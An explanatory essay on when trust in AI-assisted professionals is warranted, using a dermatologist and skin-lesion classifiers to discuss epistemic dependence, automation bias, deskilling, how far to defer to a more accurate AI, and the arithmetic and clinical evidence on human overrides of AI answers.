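# Keeping professionals engaged when they work with AI, so that trust in their expertise stays warranted

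## What makes trust in an expert warranted, and what AI assistance changes

Doctors, lawyers, engineers and scientists give advice that most recipients cannot check. People accept it because they believe the professional understands the subject and will answer for the advice. That trust is warranted when the professional is competent, honest and answerable in the matter at hand. Many professionals now work with artificial intelligence (AI) systems that draft, calculate, diagnose or recommend. These systems may improve the advice, but the professional may no longer understand it well enough to answer for it.

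A dermatologist photographs a dark patch on a patient's ear through a dermatoscope, an illuminated magnifying lens, and an AI classifies the image as a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless warty growth. She tells the patient that the patch is harmless and that there is no need to come back. She may have studied the lesion and diagnosed it herself before seeing that the AI's classification matched, or she may have glanced at the screen and read out the label. The patient cannot tell which happened, because the dermatologist would say the same thing in both cases.

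When a dermatologist uses AI, it can matter a good deal which AI she uses and how expert she is. *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis* (Lynch, 2026) shows an invasive melanoma on the ear that two leading general-purpose AI models both misdiagnosed as a seborrhoeic keratosis and would have discharged. Lynch, a dermatologist, gave 200 biopsy-proven lesions to both models and to an image-recognition network of a 2015 design, fine-tuned on public skin images. The older network picked the right diagnosis out of six for 125 lesions (62%), while the general-purpose models did so for 84 and 85 (42%). These were hard cases, since even the harmless lesions had worried a clinician enough to justify a biopsy. *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026) describes a study in *JAMA Dermatology* that found an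 AI model more accurate than less experienced clinicians but less accurate than expert dermatologists. If the AI's judgment silently replaces the dermatologist's, a beginner's patient may therefore benefit, but an expert's patient loses something.

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, an AI called DERM now discharges patients with harmless lesions without a dermatologist across 18 trusts of England's National Health Service. It is clear who did the thinking in those cases, but much less clear when a human expert still delivers the verdict.

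### Depending on someone one cannot check

Philosophers call the patient's position epistemic dependence, which means relying on someone's judgment without being able to check it oneself. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes a layperson who believes a claim because they have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it. The layperson's reasons are evidence that the expert knows the subject, but they add nothing to the evidence for the claim itself. For example, learning about the examination does not strengthen the medical evidence that the patient's lesion is harmless.

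Hardwig concluded that a rational layperson should usually defer. An evening of reading about skin lesions would only replace a trained view with a cruder one. The patient may raise an objection, but it takes the expert's training to judge whether the objection is any good. Hardwig allowed exceptions where the expert has a stake in the outcome, acts in bad faith or covers for colleagues. Such suspicions weigh more with a layperson than with a fellow expert, who can ignore the motive and test the argument. (Philosophers also dispute what deference involves: on the pre-emption view the authority's verdict replaces one's own reasons, and on the total evidence view one weighs the two together.)

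All this holds only if the chain of appeals to authority ends with someone who has the necessary evidence. If the dermatologist merely read the label off the screen, she has no worked-out grounds for a diagnosis of this lesion. At best she has grounds for thinking that the AI is usually right about lesions like it, which puts her in B's position, one link further along the chain. A 2022 Cambridge dissertation, *Experts & AI systems, explanation & trust*, likewise treats the user of an AI as roughly a novice dealing with an expert, badly placed to confirm the system's answers.

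Experts have always relied on other people's work. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom could not have explained how the team had arrived at a given number in it. He still wanted to count the result as knowledge, whether each physicist knew it at second hand or only the group as a whole did. So relying on an AI does not automatically stop an expert's conclusion from counting as knowledge, any more than relying on a pathology laboratory does. But in the physics team, someone had carried out each analysis and could defend it to the rest. When an AI supplies a step that nobody can reconstruct, the expert has to rely on the AI's test record. That record may be good evidence, but it shows how the AI performs across a class of lesions, not whether it is right about a particular patient's lesion.

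### What a layperson can go on, and what AI does to it

Hardwig described laypeople's reliance on experts as blind, but Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought that laypeople could often do better. He defined an expert as someone with a large fund of true beliefs in a field and the skill to apply it to new questions. That skill may include using "some external apparatus or data-banks", so someone who consults an AI can still be an expert. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice could use to choose between two rival experts: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people who know the field (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. The same evidence bears on whether to trust a single expert, and AI affects each kind differently.

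**Arguments.** A novice can seldom judge an expert's premises, but he can notice how she argues, e.g. that she answers every objection while her rival answers none. Goldman considered this a reasonable but inconclusive sign of superior knowledge. He was warier of quick, smooth replies, which a well-coached witness can also give. A written argument is much weaker evidence of expertise once an AI may have written both the case and the rebuttals, because its quality no longer depends on what the expert knows. A live conversation keeps more of its value as evidence.

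A related sign of trustworthiness, which remains fairly useful when experts work with AI, is whether they hold themselves accountable to their peers' demands for justification. *Judging Expert Trustworthiness* (Bennett, 2022) discusses this among other criteria from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. A layperson can sometimes see an expert fail to do this by answering an objection with the same claim again. An expert who took her answer from an AI and cannot reconstruct the reasoning behind it may be able to do little more than repeat it.

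**Agreement.** Goldman's treatment of consensus is the most useful part of his paper here, and it needs a little probability. Let H be the claim that the lesion is harmless. When expert X asserts H, the weight of her word depends on how much likelier she is to assert it if H is true than if H is false. Say she calls 90% of harmless lesions harmless, and 10% of dangerous ones. Her verdict then multiplies the odds of H by 0.9/0.1, or 9. If a second expert Y agrees, the odds change by a further factor:

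P(Y asserts H, given that X asserts H and H is true) / P(Y asserts H, given that X asserts H and H is false)

If Y is as accurate as X and works independently, this factor is again 9, and the two verdicts together raise the odds 81-fold. If Y simply follows X, the factor is 1 and the agreement adds no evidence. Goldman points out that the same is true if Y agrees with X 80% of the time, whether or not X is right.

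Ten dermatologists who read the same AI's label off ten screens therefore count as one opinion. The formula also applies to a single dermatologist using the AI, with the AI as X and the dermatologist as Y. Her agreement adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree when the AI is right than when it is wrong. If she would accept 95% of its correct "harmless" verdicts and 50% of its mistaken ones, her agreement multiplies the odds that the verdict is correct by 1.9. If she would accept 95% of both, her agreement adds nothing, however distinguished she is. She does not have to start from scratch, because on Goldman's account a person who hears X's view is also partly independent if they think of objections that X never considered and find answers to them.

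**Credentials.** A degree or licence shows that established experts once found the holder competent. It is good evidence of what she could do then, weaker evidence of what she can do after years of working with an AI, and no evidence that she used her competence on the patient's ear.

AI assistance has changed little about how laypeople can judge an expert's interests, and they can often find the relevant facts. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. When a clinic uses AI, patients have reason to ask about other interests too, such as the clinic's need to see more patients per hour. Goldman also worried about biases shared across a whole profession, because they make agreement among experts seem like stronger evidence than it is. A flaw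 in an AI that most of a profession uses would have the same effect.

Goldman thought an expert's **track record** was perhaps the best evidence for judging their expertise. A novice who cannot predict an eclipse can still see whether it happens when the expert said it would, and a car owner who could not have diagnosed a fault can see that the engine now runs. This method still works with AI, provided one is clear about whose record it is. If a dermatologist used an AI, her past successes belong to the pair. They support trust in the pair on similar cases with the same AI, but they do not show how well she would do alone or whether she would catch the AI's next mistake. The method also works poorly when she discharges a patient, because the patient may not learn for a long time that the decision was wrong.

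### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is the patient's attitude, while trustworthiness is a quality of the dermatologist, and either can exist without the other. Bennett follows the philosopher Onora O'Neill in holding that trust is valuable only when it is placed in trustworthy people, so increasing trust is not an achievement in itself.

The qualities people look for when deciding whom to trust are fairly well established. Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015), in *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, had 237 people read a scientist's blog entry about a drug for improving mental performance and rate the writer on pairs of opposite adjectives. The ratings fell into three groups, which were expertise (competent, experienced, qualified), integrity (honest, sincere, fair) and benevolence (moral, responsible, considerate), and the pattern fitted the answers of a second sample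 of 345. The scientist was fictional, and readers had only one text, a blurred photograph and an invented affiliation to judge from, which shows how readily people ascribe these qualities on thin evidence. A well-written text by an AI under a professional's name could presumably earn similar ratings.

Benevolence matters most when the expert moves from stating facts to giving advice. Bennett distinguishes believing a doctor's statement from following her recommendation. A patient with breast cancer may accept everything her doctor says about the tumour but doubt the advice, because the doctor has not understood what the patient cares about. Similarly, an AI's label may establish what the patch on the ear is, but whether to remove it anyway, for peace of mind or for looks, depends on the patient.

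Hatherley (2020) argues in *Limits of trust in medical AI* that a patient could rely on an AI in place of a dermatologist but could not trust it. He contrasts a burglar, who relies on a homeowner leaving at nine every Monday, with a man in chronic pain who trusts the doctor who has treated him for 15 years. Both expect something of another person, but the man in pain also counts on his doctor's good will, and the doctor, unlike the homeowner, takes on an obligation. An AI has no good will, and nobody could sensibly blame it for a fatal misdiagnosis. We would instead hold the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital responsible.

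Hatherley also quotes writers who hold that confidence in a system's accuracy is all that matters. The dispute is partly about what "trust" means, and it may not matter to a patient who mainly wants the cancer found. The point about blame holds under either definition, because somebody has to answer for the diagnosis. Clients appear to agree. In the experiment reported in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), their trust judgments stayed anchored to the human adviser even when an AI visibly corrected the advice.

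### Engagement

If the dermatologist has to answer for the diagnosis, she must have had some part in it. Engagement means that the expert forms a view of the case, can give reasons for the conclusion, and could notice if the AI were wrong. We can ask her about each part. What did she think the lesion was, based on what she saw? Which of its features support a keratosis, and what would have made her think of melanoma? If the AI had also labelled the melanoma in Lynch's test a keratosis, would she have questioned it?

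A person can pass one of these tests and fail another. Someone with medical training can find reasons for almost any label after reading it, so good reasons do not prove that she would have rejected a bad label. She may also form her own view and drop it as soon as the AI disagrees. The ability to notice errors makes her agreement worth having, as the fraction above shows, but it is also the hardest of these abilities to observe, because an attentive dermatologist and an inattentive one leave identical records when the AI is right.

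A professional can be present and sign off on work without being engaged in it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper on the control of industrial plants, mentions the practice of making operators keep a written log so that they would watch their instruments. Bainbridge observed that people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are."

Expertise does not guarantee that professionals understand the work they do with AI. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a technology company spend 30 minutes on a data analysis with an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step work by itself. The task was to predict which employees would leave, using data that did not record who had left. On its own, the agent made up the missing column from the same figures it then used for prediction,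 so the accuracy of about 90% it reported was meaningless. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants how their own model worked. Experts in data analysis averaged 51% on these questions and novices 22%, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One of those three had delegated the whole task to three AI subagents and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

### Opacity, automation bias, anchoring and deskilling

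A system has *opacity* when people cannot in practice follow how it gets from input to output. The idea comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who had computer simulations in mind. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, stresses the practical problem that the person who must decide cannot survey the steps in time. He adds that human minds are often opaque in this sense too, and that physicists used inscrutable simulations productively for years. Opacity is therefore no reason to reject an AI. Schliesser argues that it makes skilled checking more valuable, since an answer that arrives without its steps is fragile until someone competent has examined it. His argument is most persuasive where there is no easy independent test of the answer. It is less persuasive when a biopsy can settle the nature of a lesion without anyone following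 the AI's steps.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. For example, a dermatologist may notice a lesion's irregular border but disregard it because the AI labelled the lesion harmless.

*Anchoring* is the influence of a first answer on later judgment, whoever gave it. A doctor who has read "keratosis" looks for signs of keratosis. Her own first impression can anchor her in the same way.

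*Deskilling* is the loss of an ability through disuse. A trainee who has always worked with AI and never learned to read a lesion has a different problem, because they have no earlier skill to revive.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Bainbridge explained how operators' skills fall into disuse and their monitoring suffers when a machine works well. She wrote mainly about operators of chemical plants and power stations, with some examples from aircraft. Her argument starts with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not automate, and must also monitor the system and take over when it fails.

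Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, in a few moves, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of only monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Monitoring also weakens operators' knowledge, because people recall best what they use often and learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge noted a worry that the automated systems of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

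An operator who has to take over suddenly also doesn't know what the process has been doing. Manual controllers used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for this. The operator takes over when something has gone wrong, which is when the job requires more skill than usual.

Monitoring an automated system is hard. Laboratory studies have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too serious to control.

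The irony most relevant to professional work is that the company installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, and then asked the operator to check its decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", since if human judgment is inadequate for the decision, the operator has no sound standard for accepting or rejecting the computer's answer. She concluded, as a final irony, that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

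The effect on practice carries over to the clinic. The more often the AI is right, the less often a dermatologist has to work out a diagnosis that matters, and the less prepared she is for the lesion it gets wrong. How much skill professionals have actually lost has to be measured. The difficulty of checking a better judge also carries over, but only in part, because a dermatologist who is less accurate overall may still recognise some of the AI's mistakes. Her work differs in other ways. She is not staring at a dial, lesions do not run out of control within seconds, and she can order a biopsy when in doubt.

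### What engagement costs

The obvious remedy is to have experts work through every case themselves, but this takes time, a burden Ma and colleagues call a "diligence tax". When time ran out in their study, the seven participants who understood their analysis best had completed 30.4% of the required work on average, while the eleven who understood it least had completed 76.1%. Two designers handed in complete notebooks and scored zero on understanding. The better-informed group's analyses were somewhat sounder (62% against 51% on the researchers' scale), but with so few people that difference could be chance. Understanding almost certainly takes time, but this was a small study at one company with a tight time limit, so it cannot show how large the gap would be over a week.

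Engagement can also reduce accuracy. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which computer assistance made operators perform worse because they still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. An expert who overrides a more accurate AI risks replacing a right answer with a wrong one. Hatherley points out that an AI can reduce human error in medicine only if clinicians usually give its output more weight than their own intuitions.

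A dermatologist who works out every diagnosis herself sees fewer patients and may sometimes overrule an AI that was right. If she relies on the AI's record instead, she is faster and perhaps more often correct, but when a patient asks why a patch of skin is harmless, she can honestly say only how often the AI has been right about other patients' skin.

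## Deciding how far to defer to an AI that is often more accurate

An AI may classify skin lesions more accurately than the dermatologist who uses it. When the two disagree, the AI is then more likely to be right, so it seems she should adopt its answer. But if she always does, her own examination never changes a diagnosis, and it is unclear why she should do one. Philosophers have long debated how much weight to give to a better-placed authority, and their answers for human authorities apply reasonably well to AI. But those answers don't settle which disagreements an individual dermatologist should act on, so she also has to count how often her overrides turn out to be right.

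### The case for replacing one's own reasons

A dermatologist who held the *pre-emption view* would let the AI's verdict replace her own reasons, giving no weight to what she had noticed about a lesion's border or colour. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, defends the view with ideas that the legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed for political authority. She argues that people should treat someone as an authority if they conscientiously judge that believing what the authority believes is more likely to lead them to the truth than working it out themselves. She allows that things other than people, such as a GPS system, can be authorities.

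One argument for the view concerns track records. In Raz's example, an investor is deciding whether to sell shares and has a better-informed adviser. If he follows her except when his own reasons seem strong to him, his record will be worse than if he had always followed her. Similarly, if an AI is right in 95 of 100 cases and a dermatologist in 85, she will be right in 95 if she always adopts the AI's answer, but in only 90 on average if she tosses a coin whenever they disagree.

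Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, accepts pre-emption but thinks that this argument for it fails. An investor must either sell or not sell, but someone deciding what to believe can also suspend judgment, which avoids some errors but also misses some truths. Zagzebski replies that the authority can suspend judgment too, and that one does best to follow the authority then as well. Her reply doesn't help with an AI that has to pick one of six labels for every image, as the AIs in Lynch's test did. A dermatologist who disagrees with such an AI may have good reason to treat the question as open and take a biopsy.

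Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* gives probably the best argument for the view. An expert has normally considered all the evidence a layperson has, and has weighed it more competently. A layperson who adds her own evidence to the expert's verdict therefore counts that evidence twice, and may also weigh it badly. Her conclusion will differ at least slightly from the expert's, and the difference is most likely a mistake. Grundmann compares her reasons to the red appearance of some objects after a trustworthy colleague has explained that a red light is shining on them. The objects may look as red as before, but their appearance is no longer evidence of their colour.

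Grundmann says this argument fails if the layperson has evidence that the expert lacks, if the expert is judging outside their field, or if the same evidence reasonably supports more than one answer. He considers such cases unusual between laypeople and experts, but they must be much more common between professionals and AI. The AI may have received a single photograph, while the dermatologist has felt the lesion, looked at the rest of the skin and heard that the patch bled last week. She is also an expert, so when she and the AI read the same photograph differently, it is less safe to assume that the mistake is hers.

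Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, extends the pre-emption view to AI to criticise it. He thinks some AI systems could count as "artificial epistemic authorities" because they are demonstrably reliable and better placed than their users. Under what he calls *AI Preemptionism*, the output of such a system should replace the user's own reasons. Lange grants that this can look even more attractive than deferring to a person. An AI with a narrow task does not get tired, its results are easier to reproduce, and it has no fee or career at stake, although the company that sells it has a financial interest.

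### Lange's objections

Lange argues that the standard objections to pre-emption, including the worry about uncritical deference, become more serious when the authority is an AI. No authority considers everything, but users who know that an AI has an excellent record, and cannot follow how it works, may assume that it has taken their reasons into account. The dermatologist might not mention the bleeding because she assumes the AI has allowed for it. This danger is real, but a defender of pre-emption can answer that she has misapplied the view, since Grundmann exempts evidence that the authority lacked.

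Another objection concerns entrenchment. People raised in a community with bad authorities may learn to trust exactly the wrong sources, and pre-emption gives them no way out. Lange thinks AI makes this harder to notice, because AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt and no reasoning that a user could fault. That describes an image classifier better than a current language model, which can write out its reasoning at length. But this written reasoning is a poor guide because, as Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Consilium*, it can rationalise an answer the model reached in some other way. Entrenchment is a smaller worry in dermatology, where biopsies regularly show who was wrong, than in fields where nobody learns the right answer for years.

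The objection most relevant to engagement is that people who defer lose their own reasons for what they believe. Jäger (2015), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, had already criticised Zagzebski's view for asking people to replace all their previous reasons with the fact that an authority believes something. Human experts can usually offer some reasons in return, but a doctor who gives up her own reasoning for an opaque AI's verdict may get none. Lange concludes that she then depends on the AI without understanding the diagnosis.

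Grundmann's partial answer is that the replaced reasons stay in a person's mind but stop counting towards the conclusion. A dermatologist could work out her own diagnosis, remember every feature that supports it, and still adopt the AI's label. Pre-emption allows her to stay engaged but gives her no reason to. Keren's account of trust makes the problem harder, since he holds that trusting someone means seeing a reason not to take precautions against them. Parents who install cameras to watch the babysitter do not trust the babysitter. By the same standard, a dermatologist cannot fully trust an AI while checking its answers as a precaution, yet her employer may be paying her to do that checking.

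### The total evidence view and its four conditions

Lange prefers the *total evidence view*, on which one weighs an authority's verdict together with one's own reasons. He turns it into a rule with exceptions. The user should withhold deference, or reconsider it, in any of these four situations:

- **Domain mismatch.** The question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the AI. For example, the patient is a baby and the validation study included only adults.
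- **Signs of unreliability.** There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, such as a run of biopsies that contradict the AI on one type of lesion.
- **A conflicting authority.** A person or another AI of comparable reliability disagrees.
- **Evidence the AI probably lacked.** The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider, such as last week's bleeding.

Otherwise, the user defers.

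Lange's view is closer to pre-emption than one might expect, since Grundmann also makes exceptions for questions outside the authority's domain and for evidence that the authority lacked. The two views differ in principle over evidence that the AI and the dermatologist share. Under Lange's definition, she should weigh her own reading of the photograph along with the AI's label. But under his rule, she should defer unless one of the exceptions applies, and her different reading of the same photograph is an exception only if she is about as reliable as the AI, because she then counts as a conflicting authority. So when the AI is clearly better than she is, she does what a pre-emptionist would do.

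Lange argues that his rule protects expertise, because experts must stay active enough to notice the exceptions. He offers no evidence that they would, and they need to do little to follow the rule. A manager can check whether a type of lesion falls within the AI's domain, and a clerk can tally its errors. The conflicting authority may be a second AI. Only the search for missing evidence requires someone to attend to the patient, and a dermatologist could do that without diagnosing anything. If she asked about bleeding, growth and medication, heard nothing unusual and adopted the AI's label, she would have followed the rule perfectly. She would have no view of her own and no reasons to give the patient, and she would notice only the errors her questions happened to reveal. If she did not look for exceptions, she would find none, and "otherwise defer" would apply to every patient.

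To keep her engaged, the rule must also require her to examine the lesion and settle on a provisional diagnosis, with reasons, before she decides whether to defer. This takes time with every patient. Whether it also makes the diagnoses more accurate depends on how well she judges when to overrule the AI.

### The arithmetic of overrides

Suppose an AI answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a lesion is malignant, correctly in 950 of 1,000 cases. A dermatologist reviews every answer and corrects 30 of the 50 errors, but she also overrides 70 correct answers. That leaves 950 + 30 − 70 = 910 correct answers, so her review has lowered accuracy from 95% to 91%. If she had overridden only 20 correct answers, accuracy would have risen to 96%.

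When there are only two possible answers, each override either corrects an error by the AI or introduces one. The dermatologist therefore improves on the AI if and only if more than half of her overrides are right. In the first case 30 of 100 were right, and in the second 30 of 50 were.

We can also write this as a condition on her ability to tell good answers from bad ones. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that she catches, and *w* the share of its correct answers that she wrongly overrides. Their joint accuracy is

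a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

and this is greater than *a* only if

c / w > a / (1 − a)

When the AI is 95% accurate, the right-hand side is 19, so she must be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a correct one. If she catches 60% of the errors, she must override fewer than 3.2% of the correct answers. If the next version is 99% accurate, the required ratio rises to 99, and she must override fewer than about 0.6% of the correct answers. So a dermatologist whose skill has not changed can go from improving the results to making them worse.

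The condition also shows how much the track-record argument justifies. Suppose she is right in 85% of cases, the AI is right in 95%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the AI is right about 77% of the time, so she should not override it every time. But if she can identify a group of disagreements in which she is usually right, she can improve on the AI's accuracy by overriding it in those cases. The psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example is a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema tonight, when an observer knows he has just broken his leg. The observer should overrule the formula, even if he or she is a poor judge of cinema-going in general.

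A professional's disagreement with the AI can be useful even when overriding the AI would be a mistake. Take again the dermatologist who accepts 95% of the AI's correct answers and half of its wrong ones. When she objects, the chance that the AI is wrong rises from 5% to about 34%. That is too low to justify replacing its answer with hers, and doing so every time she objected would lower accuracy from 95% to just under 93%. But it is a good reason to take a biopsy or ask a colleague.

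So far, all errors have counted equally. If missing a melanoma is as bad as 20 unnecessary biopsies, she should question a "harmless" label whenever she thinks the chance of melanoma is above 1 in 21. To overrule a "dangerous" label and send the patient home, she should be more than 95% sure the lesion is harmless. When there are more than two possible answers, she may also replace one wrong answer with another, so she has to compare the number of errors she corrected with the number she introduced.

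*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a version of the more-than-half condition and applies its framework to seven clinical studies. In each study, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer (simulated in five of the studies) and then gave a final answer. The last column below is calculated from the paper's counts and includes every final answer that differed from the AI's.

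| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gastrointestinal bleeding, endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 414 of 1,116 (37%) |
| Heartbeat patterns, ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% | 72 of 174 (41%) |
| Knee lesions, MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 203 of 452 (45%) |
| Small-bowel lesions, capsule endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 339 of 699 (48%) |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 83% | 80% | 84% | 546 of 906 (60%) |
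| Spinal fractures, X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 1,199 of 1,623 (74%) |

In the four studies where the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, fewer than half of the clinicians' overrides were right. The clinicians all gained from the AI, but they would have gained more by accepting every answer.

Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. However, their own counts from the bleeding study suggest that clinicians relied on the AI too little. When clinicians were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their own diagnosis 410 times and abandoned it only 75 times. Most of the damage came when they were wrong at first and the AI was right, because they kept their own diagnosis in 649 of those 1,025 cases. These clinicians had formed their own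 views before they saw the AI's answer. Forming a view is part of engagement, but it can also make people harder to correct.

### Evidence on experts with AI and AI alone

The best-known trial of doctors working with a language model had a similar result. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All of them could use their usual resources, and half could also use OpenAI's GPT-4. Graders who did not know which physicians had GPT-4 scored the diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%, and its estimated advantage over the physicians without it was 16 percentage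 points.

The physicians thus had access to a model that outscored them and gained little or nothing from it. One possible reason is that the researchers had carefully refined the prompt for the model's solo runs, while the physicians wrote their own. The size of the model's solo advantage is also uncertain, because it comes from three runs on six cases and could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 30 points. The trial also did not test whether the model could examine patients and record the relevant findings, which is a large part of the work in a clinic and had already been done for these cases.

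In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone also published a meta-analysis of 370 comparisons from 106 experiments in medicine and other fields. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that this depended heavily on which was better. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better.

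Most of the AI in those experiments was older and non-generative. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered only generative AI, in an almost entirely different set of 420 papers, and found much the same. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The 0.35 figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because most experimenters never tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. Results varied so widely between experiments that the average is a poor prediction for any particular workplace. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction, with only small human checks. Still, two analyses of largely separate evidence both found that adding a person to an AI does not, on average, give the best available result.

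Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different subtasks. They caution that this is only a correlation across experiments, but it makes sense given the override condition, because a person who does a different part of the job can contribute without having to outperform the AI at its part.

Reviews of clinical studies are broadly consistent with this. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Feuerriegel, 2025) reports that language models improved physicians' accuracy by 0.20 standard deviations across 15 studies, a small gain. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians with AI did not consistently outperform AI alone, but describes the evidence as highly uncertain. Bokov and colleagues report that in two more recent randomised trials, one of them on treatment decisions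 rather than diagnosis, GPT-4 or a purpose-built AI helped physicians, but physicians with AI had no clear advantage over the AI alone. In an analysis of 52 clinical studies, summarised in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, junior clinicians gained more from AI than senior ones.

Experts can still add accuracy to a strong AI, at least on hard cases. A 2025 paper by Lam and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health* found that physicians' input improved AI models' diagnoses of complex cases, according to the trade-press article *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions*. But many of the models in these studies are now out of date, and each improvement in AI raises the standard that an expert's overrides have to meet. Experts will find it increasingly hard to add accuracy by giving a second opinion on the same evidence. They have a better chance if they bring evidence that the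 AI did not have.

### Expertise that belongs to the human and AI together

Accuracy is only part of what people want from an expert. *Experts or Authorities?* (Ferrario, Facchini and Termine, 2024) argues that even a highly accurate AI is not an expert, because expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack. Lange disagrees, at least about authority, which he thinks a system can have through reliability and superior access to the truth. The claim that AI lacks understanding is also harder to defend for a language model that can answer objections than for an image classifier. Ferrario and colleagues also claim that when a person successfully makes an AI their own, a hybrid agent emerges that can be both an expert and an authority. This second claim is useful even to people who doubt the first. We should then ask whether to trust the hybrid rather than the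 AI.

For that to hold, the person has to supply what the AI is missing. Otherwise the patient is relying on the AI, and the dermatologist is only passing on its diagnosis. If understanding is the missing part, as Ferrario and colleagues believe, she must engage with the case enough to give reasons for the diagnosis and notice when the AI's label does not fit the patient. She should also know what information the AI received and add what it didn't have.

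A pair also needs its own track record. In a later paper, *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) propose treating a pair's past success as evidence that their way of working is reliable for a given task. They point out several limits. We can tell whether the pair did better than either member alone only once the right answers are known, so the record cannot show whether to believe the professional or the AI about the next patient. If both members are poor judges, the pair can outperform each of them and still be poor. A good average may hide failures with some groups of patients, and a small gain in accuracy may take too much time and attention. The record may also stop being valid when the developer updates the AI.

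A hybrid can understand the case well and still be less accurate than its AI alone. The patient then gets an explanation and advice that fits their circumstances, but also some extra errors. That might be a reasonable trade when choosing between treatments, but it is a bad one when sorting thousands of photographs.

### Choosing a role for each task

A dermatologist reads images, takes histories, and chooses and explains treatments, and she need not defer to AI to the same degree in each task. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) suggests asking, for each task, who has shown greater competence, who has relevant information the other lacks, when to accept the AI's recommendation automatically, and when a human must review it. The answers lead to one of three roles.

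The expert should make the decision herself, using the AI's answer as one input, if she is at least as accurate as the AI or has important evidence that it lacks. She should also do so if the answer depends on what the client wants, e.g. whether to remove a harmless patch to improve appearance. In this role she is fully engaged and can answer for the result. The meta-analysis from 2024 supports this role for tasks that people do better than AI, since on those tasks the two together did better than either alone. The role takes the most time, and if the AI is much better at the task, the expert's involvement leads to worse decisions for her clients.

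If the AI is more accurate but the expert can recognise some of its errors, she can check it instead. This is the most natural arrangement and probably the easiest to get wrong, because people tend to assume that a human check must help. It needs evidence that more than half of her overrides are right or, if some kinds of error are more serious than others, that her overrides do more good than harm. If 30 of her first 50 overrides are right, that could still be luck, and it takes about 100 overrides at the same rate to be reasonably confident. In the example where she raised accuracy to 96%, that would mean reviewing 2,000 cases and finding out the right answer whenever she overruled the AI.

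Until she has that evidence, she can narrow her checks. Lange's conditions are a good list of what to look for, particularly lesions unlike those in the validation study and facts about the patient that the AI never received. If her only reason to disagree is a different impression of the same photograph, she should ask for a biopsy or a second reading rather than replace the AI's answer with her own.

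Some tasks are better handed over to AI entirely. An August 2026 article in Medical Economics argues that once an AI alone is reliably better than physicians alone at a task, adding a physician tends to make outcomes worse. It also quotes the American College of Physicians' position that AI should complement clinicians' decision-making, not supplant it. Accuracy alone cannot settle this disagreement, because the College may also care about who is responsible for a decision. But a hospital can take responsibility for choosing an AI, monitoring it and compensating patients for its mistakes without having a doctor approve each result.

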